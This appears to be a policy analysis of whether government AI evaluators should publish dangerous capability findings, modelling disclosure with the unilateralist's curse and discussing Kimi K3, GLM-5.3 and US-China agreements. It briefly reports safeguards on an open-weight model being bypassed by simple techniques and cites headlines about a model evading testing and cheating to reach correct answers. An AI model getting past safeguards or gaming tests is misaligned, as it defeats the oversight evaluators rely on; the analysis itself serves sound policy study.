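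The assessment was also narrow. It covered only hacking, whereas CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2 also covered general ability, biological questions and resistance to hijacking. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared seven days after the model's release and was labelled "preliminary". CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 report 22 days after that model's release and published it nine days later. The institutes said that the way Kimi K3 was hosted had limited them to a few tests, so they based their overall hacking estimate on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to run more tests once it had the weights, but its blog listed no follow-up by 25 November.

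Publishing early therefore had a drawback, but waiting for a report as thorough as the one on GLM-5.2 would have delayed the warning until mid-August, about three weeks after the weights came out.

### Two evaluators among many

Joint publication can improve a decision. Suppose two evaluators average their estimates of a harmful finding (V* = −1) and publish only if the average is above zero. If their errors are independent, they publish 7.9% of the time, compared with 15.9% for one evaluator deciding alone. If half the variance in their errors is shared, they publish 12.4% of the time. UK AISI and CAISI probably share a good deal of their error, since they use some of the same tests and both governments had an interest in publicising weaknesses in a Chinese rival's model.

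This improvement applies only to the two evaluators' own decision. If two of twenty independent evaluators agree to stay silent, the chance that at least one publishes a harmful finding falls only from 96.8% to 95.5%. No agreement between the UK and US institutes could have kept Kimi K3's abilities secret, even if both had thought secrecy wise.

Other evaluators were already testing Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, published results on the model's general abilities the day after its launch. In August an American security company published its own test, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The next leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, drew at least four evaluators, none of which needed the others' permission to publish. CAISI published an assessment of its hacking ability on 17 September, and Anthropic,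 Epoch AI and the security company Irregular had all published theirs by the end of October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Irregular's assessment.

Access to Kimi K3 was slightly limited in the first days. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. Some of the institutes' evidence was also hard for outsiders to reproduce, because few could run the leading US models with their safeguards off and The Last Ones appears to be a private test. The institutes could therefore have kept the comparison with American models to themselves, but an outsider could still have used ExploitBench or its own simulated network to learn roughly what Kimi K3 could do.

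A private report to Moonshot would not have fixed much either. The company could have strengthened the safeguards on its own servers, but CAISI (2026) points out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The only complete remedy was to withhold the weights, and neither institute could order Moonshot to do that. Clark argues in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy ideas assume a small number of companies whose systems somebody can supervise, and that releasing a model like Kimi K3 removes this control.

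### The same sentence for defenders and attackers

The institutes' most sensitive statement was that Kimi K3 could attack a weakly defended network by itself. An attacker who read it learned that the model was worth trying and would not refuse. But a criminal group could have learned this cheaply by trying Kimi K3 on a practice network. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 in computing. The group most able to misuse the model probably needed the institutes' advice least.

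Most defenders, by contrast, rely on tests run by others. A company with a small, badly protected network is unlikely to build a simulation and test every new model on it, so it probably depends on a security supplier or government agency that reads the results. This makes the statement more useful to defenders than to attackers, even though both can read it.

Four days was still very little notice. A company could install overdue updates or close an exposed account in that time, but it could not rebuild its network. Most of the benefit must have come later, from defenders who started preparing because of the assessment, and nobody has measured how many did.

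The institutes also found that Kimi K3 was not close to the best American models at hacking. Officials might have assumed otherwise, because Moonshot's own tests put it just behind those models on general work. Accurate reassurance helps governments avoid panicked restrictions, but it can also make people complacent, and in this case it did not hold for long. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 eight weeks later, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that this model could build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, but Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, also got working exploits from GLM-5.3.

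On balance, publishing the assessment looks right. It was of little use to attackers because they could test the model themselves, and withholding it would have left defenders worse informed without hiding anything for long.

### How long secrecy about a closed model lasts

Withholding a finding helps more when it concerns a closed model, but it helps less once an open-weight model with the same ability is released, because anyone can then discover the ability directly. The time between the two releases is a rough upper limit on how long withholding the finding can help.

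AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases its estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific hacking skill, open-weight models were four or five months behind. On simulated networks they were up to seven months behind, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a separate estimate for Epoch AI, using a combined index of hacking ability.

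| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

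AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with a similar kind of ability, is partial evidence of the timing. It arrived within about five months and ten days of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April; CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 by 17 September. Fasano and colleagues compare the two models' ability to build exploits but do not claim that they are equally good at it.

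The time that withholding buys is shorter than the full delay, because an evaluator needs time to test the model and write up the result. Let g be the number of months between the closed model's release and the first open-weight match, and d the number of months after release at which the evaluator would otherwise publish. Withholding then buys at most

g − d

months. An evaluator that is ready to publish one month after release can gain three to six months by staying silent.

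On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models, with their hacking safeguards off, had broken into a simulated network in every completed run. The network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one will match GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027. AISI could therefore have gained only about one to four months by withholding the result. The later date seems more likely, because the delay has been longer on simulated networks than on narrow tasks.

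Even those months depend on nobody else publishing first. GPT-5.5 showed hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's in the same month, so evaluators of one company's model would have achieved little by keeping quiet unless evaluators of the other had kept quiet too.

The delay could also change. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests one reason Kimi K3 was so much better at general work than at hacking. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples to learn from. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. The evidence that open models generally lag further in hacking than in general ability is mixed. Epoch AI finds an average delay of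 only four months for general ability since January 2026, shorter than its figure for hacking. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old model in general ability and a four-month-old one in hacking.

AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare, which is the main argument against staying silent throughout it. If an evaluator says nothing for five months and an open-weight model then arrives, attackers and defenders learn of the ability at the same time. Anthropic handled Mythos Preview better by announcing what the model could do while restricting who could use it. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's selected partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before models with similar abilities became widely available. Those vulnerabilities still had to be fixed, but the partners at least had a head start.

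The case for withholding an attack method is stronger, because defenders can often prepare without it. A software exploit loses most of its value once people have installed the fix, so withholding it for a few months may be enough. AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other abilities. In biology, for example, nobody can protect people against a new pathogen as quickly as a company can update a browser, so a delay of four to seven months might end long before a defence is ready.

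## Whether institutes and rival states can agree on disclosure

UK AISI and CAISI could publish together in July because their governments are friendly and had similar reasons to report on a third country's model. Agreeing to withhold a finding is harder, because any one country can publish it alone.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents defer to existing institutions such as laws, but they warn that this can fail across borders. Where no international law applies, deferring to national laws creates a new unilateralist situation in which the nations are the agents. The nation with the most favourable view of disclosure is the most likely to allow it, and people everywhere can then read what is disclosed.

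National rules still help, because they reduce the number of independent decisions. With twenty evaluators spread evenly over five countries, independent errors, and a harmful finding (V* = −1), the chance of publication is 96.8% if each evaluator decides alone. It falls to 57.8% if one official decides for each country, and to 10.9% if each country instead averages its four evaluators' estimates. Good national procedures could therefore greatly reduce the risk of harmful publication without a treaty.

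That calculation assumes that every government wants the common good and that nobody moves a finding abroad. Ron Fouchier thought he could bypass the Dutch export licence requirement by getting his manuscript to an American journal. A research team with members in five countries could publish from the most permissive one.

### How many evaluators an agreement has to bind

Suppose some of the twenty evaluators agree never to publish without the group's consent, and the group refuses. As with the proposed clearinghouse, evaluators who stay outside can still publish, and the chance that at least one does depends on how many there are. The table gives this chance for three levels of harm.

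| Evaluators outside the agreement | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no agreement) | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |

For V* = −1, an agreement must bind 80% of the twenty evaluators to bring the chance of publication just below a half, 90% to bring it below 30%, and all of them to bring it below 10%. The chance depends on how many evaluators remain outside the agreement, so a percentage is a poor target. If a hundred evaluators have the finding and 95% of them join, five remain outside and the chance is 57.8%.

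The outsiders are also unlikely to be a random selection, because evaluators who favour openness have the most reason not to join. If the five outsiders overvalue publication by half a standard deviation on average, the chance that at least one of them publishes rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. Shared errors lower the chance. If half the variance in all evaluators' errors is shared, the chance that at least one of five outsiders without this bias publishes falls to about 41%.

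An incomplete agreement reduces the expected loss most for very harmful findings. If fifteen of twenty evaluators join, the expected loss falls by 0.52 at V* = −2 (from 0.74 to 0.22), by 0.39 at V* = −1 (from 0.97 to 0.58), and by only 0.08 at V* = −0.5. Negotiators who expect some evaluators to stay outside should therefore start with the most harmful findings, which governments are also most likely to agree about.

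### What the institutes' network has agreed

The obvious place to negotiate disclosure is NAAIMES, the network of government evaluators. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and a narrower focus on the science of measurement after a meeting in San Diego. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator.

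Members have tested models together, including in an early pilot that used Britain's testing software, Inspect, and Singapore's Moonshot. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* mentions further work on joint evaluations. Joint testing improves the science, but several institutes may then learn of a dangerous result at once, so they need to agree beforehand on who may publish it.

The network met in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI, members demonstrated testing tools, discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents and marked the completion of their first guidance document. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers the evaluation process from choosing objectives to finding bugs in the test, but it has no section on whether to publish a dangerous result. It also excludes attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents and studies of how much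 a model helps people do harm, the kinds of work most likely to produce such a result.

Two of its recommendations still matter for disclosure. The first is that evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and document any methods they used to bypass safeguards. This lets others check the work, but it also leaves each evaluator with a complete record that somebody could leak. The second is preregistration, in which evaluators approve their experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model. Members could use the same step to decide which kinds of result they will publish, before anyone has a finding to show off or hide.

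The Canadian guidance that ISED published comes closest to a disclosure rule, but it is one member's advice and leaves the decision to each evaluator.

Members may be reluctant to share much with each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted what the British and American institutes know into three groups:

- They should share testing standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident by default.
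- They should decide case by case about detailed test methods, forecasts, and results for models already on the market.
- They should by default keep back results for unreleased models, along with access to those models and developers' trade secrets.

Thurnherr's reasons are that more recipients mean more leaks, that leaked results can steer attackers or competitors towards something they had not thought promising, and that developers may stop cooperating with an institute that passes on their secrets. These are good reasons, but they rule out a group decision when it would help most, which is before release, while few evaluators have the finding and the developer can still fix the model. By the time all ten members are allowed to see the result, anyone with an account can test the model. Thurnherr does allow sharing with individual trusted allies, so two or three institutes could still consult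 each other before release.

Even if the ten institutes agreed perfectly, the chance of publication at V* = −1 would still be 82.2% if ten evaluators outside the network had the same finding. The institutes' governments would also have to bind nonprofits, universities and companies at home, and most of these governments have shown no sign of wanting to.

### What rivals could tell each other

China is not in the network, but Chinese researchers have helped identify what rivals might share. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research on AI safety. They included researchers from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenAI, Anthropic and several government institutes. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting research priorities and marks some as areas of mutual interest, where companies or countries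 would gain by sharing even with competitors. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety.

One such area is defining risk thresholds. Another, closely related to disclosure, is warning others about risks. A company or country that discovers that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse may want to tell others so that they can reduce the danger. Song and colleagues add that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

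So researchers from both sides accept, at least in principle, that a warning can be shared more widely than a method. But they wrote as individuals and did not address policy. They did not agree on whom to warn, how soon, or what the recipient may do with the warning.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked more systematically at the risks that cooperation could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a rival an opening for sabotage. They judged it easier to cooperate on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations, but they did not advise against cooperating on the last two.

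Evaluations are difficult partly because a good test can show developers how to improve the model being tested. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A joint study of cyberattacks on power stations might also require each side to reveal how its own power stations work.

Rivals could write a disclosure rule together without showing each other any evaluation results. Voting on each finding would require them to share it first. This favours fixed rules about categories of findings, such as never publishing a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous, over case-by-case consultation.

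### China's organisation and the incident channel

On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that aims to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. Eight more soon joined, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Kenya is the only country that belongs to both WAICO and NAAIMES.

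WAICO currently focuses mainly on access to AI. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as helping developing countries build skills and technology, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the United Nations. Indonesia's government said WAICO covers civilian AI, according to MLex (2026). None of the stated priorities concerns what an evaluator may publish. WAICO's council can set up working groups, so the organisation could take up the subject later, but it was still settling its leadership when SESEC wrote.

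WAICO's aim of having members build open-source AI together would make an agreement on disclosure harder to enforce, because evaluators can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. China already encourages such models, but it has its own reason to care about disclosure, since its developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once an outsider has found a dangerous use for it.

At the conference the next day, President Xi Jinping called for international cooperation and for humans to keep control of AI. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Washington and Beijing both focus too much on who may have which models and too little on what the models can do. If so, neither government has yet thought much about the findings that a disclosure agreement would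 cover.

According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same conference that every nation needs a seat at the table. This is fair, since a pathogen would spread beyond the countries that test models. But no nation should have a veto. If each of the 37 WAICO members judged independently, requiring them all to consent would block a useful finding (V* = +1) 99.8% of the time, while a majority vote would almost never block it.

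Direct talks between the United States and China may matter more than either organisation. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). By September the United States wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, Reuters reported in *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) then described a proposed system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

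After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said another high-level exchange would follow by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so the channel probably rests on political promises that either side could drop.

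Officials who have a working channel for incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network, could also use it for capability findings, even though these concern what could happen rather than what already has.

### The case for a narrow agreement

The best argument that rivals could agree is that some knowledge endangers all of them. Neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist group learns from an evaluator's transcript how to make a pathogen. A government also gives up very little by withholding such a method, even if its rival doesn't, because it still has the knowledge. In most arms control, by contrast, a country that complies becomes weaker if its rival cheats.

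Competing companies have already tried to agree on what to disclose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests into what member companies might tell the public, what they might tell only trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard. The tiers are preliminary, and companies are more often subject to the same country's laws than governments are, but the tiers show that rivals can discuss categories of information without exchanging test results.

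Governments could also use the kind of notice Shevlane and colleagues suggested for developers, which reports that a model has crossed a threshold without saying how. It might give the type of danger, the threshold, the date of the test, whether the model's weights are public, and when the sender plans to say more. It would leave out prompts, scores and transcripts. In a rough precedent from the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

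Notices would help with the curse by showing how many governments have reached the same result, which an evaluator must know to set its own threshold for publishing.

A notice still reveals that the ability exists, though the next open-weight models would probably reveal a hacking ability within months. Governments should also send notices on fixed dates, even when they have nothing to report, so that a sudden message or silence doesn't become a clue like the one Georgy Flerov found.

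### The case that rivals cannot agree

A government that receives a notice may treat it as intelligence. Former US officials told Chow that talks with China were valuable because they offered insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too, which gives them reason to say less. A rival's military learns what to build next from a notice that a model can break into well-defended networks. The sender could also lie, to waste the rival's time or to hide a capability it wants to use. The recipient could check the claim only by seeing the evidence, which the notice leaves out. Bucknall and colleagues discuss audits whose results outsiders could verify, but methods for this are at an early stage.

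Breaches would also be hard to attribute. Suppose fifteen evaluators have signed an agreement and five have not, and a dangerous method appears online anonymously. Each signatory has a 2% chance of breaking the agreement, while each outsider publishes with the usual probability of 15.9%. If exactly one of the twenty published the method, there is about a one in four chance that it was a signatory, and under a 2% chance that it was any particular signatory. No government could justify sanctions with probabilities that low. It might not be able to tell a breach from an independent discovery by a twenty-first group.

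The unilateralist's curse argument also assumes that all evaluators are estimating the same value of disclosure, V*. American officials may see value in publishing a weakness in a Chinese model, while Chinese officials may see only damage to a national company. More evidence would not resolve this disagreement, because neither side has made an error. Averaging or voting would help little, since these methods correct errors. The same problem arises when a government wants to keep hacking methods for its own spies.

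Agreement is difficult even without a foreign rival. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They did not reach a deal, although both companies are American and anyone could already use the models.

These objections are stronger against consultation than against a fixed rule. A ban on publishing working methods for biological and chemical weapons would not require anyone to reveal a finding, and it covers knowledge that nearly every government wants to keep from terrorists. It would do some good even if several evaluators did not join, because the harm it aims to prevent is large. It could also survive without sanctions, since most evaluators already want to comply. Such a ban looks achievable, including between the United States and China.

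Hacking findings are a much less promising subject for agreement, because governments use the same methods and defenders often need the details. Rivals could probably agree on threshold notices at most, and these would tend to arrive late and contain little information. A promise to consult a rival before publishing seems unrealistic for either kind of finding.

### Guessing how foreign evaluators would vote

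Evaluators that can't consult each other can still follow the imagined-vote norm, under which each publishes only if it thinks a majority of those able to publish would favour publication. Following the norm doesn't require a treaty, a communication channel or disclosure between evaluators.

The norm of imagining a vote among the evaluators requires some knowledge of the others. An evaluator that knows only that the others are studying the same model has just its own estimate of the value of disclosure to go on. If that estimate is positive, its best guess is that most of the others' estimates are positive too, so it will imagine a vote in favour and publish, as it would have done without the norm.

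To see how much knowledge helps, let w be the weight that an evaluator's own opinion has in its guess about the average view:

guess = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × actual average

In a large group the actual average is close to V*. For V* = −1 the guess is then −1 + w × d, where d is the evaluator's error. This is above zero only if d is larger than 1/w. The table gives the results for twenty evaluators with independent errors.

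| Weight of the evaluator's own opinion (w) | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96.8% |
| 75% | 85% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 25% | under 0.1% |

The norm works very well for evaluators who know their colleagues, but it is nearly useless for those who mostly project their own views onto others. Evaluators in one country might meet at conferences, move between the same employers and read each other's reports, so they could plausibly reach 50% or better with each other. They probably can't with foreign evaluators, particularly those in a rival state.

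Institutes have little evidence of how their counterparts abroad decide what to disclose. Because CAISI's assessments of American models have been halted and the US testing framework is secret, even British evaluators can't easily tell what American officials would withhold. They know less about Chinese evaluators, including how many there are and whether they worry most about terrorism, theft or embarrassing a domestic company. A foreign institute's silence is also hard to interpret. The institute may think publication would do harm, it may never have found the weakness, or its government may have forbidden it to publish. Its silence is evidence about V* only in the first case.

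Evaluators could improve their guesses about what others would publish without discussing any real finding. An organiser could write twenty invented cases, ranging from a bare warning about hacking to a full protocol for a toxin, and ask institutes in many countries which ones they would publish. Everyone could then see the answers. NAAIMES could run such a survey among its members, and the researchers who met in Singapore could take it to China. People may be more cautious about an invented case than about a discovery of their own, so the answers could overstate how often institutes would withhold a real finding. Even so, an evaluator with a real finding could look up the most similar case and see whether institutes abroad had said they would withhold it.
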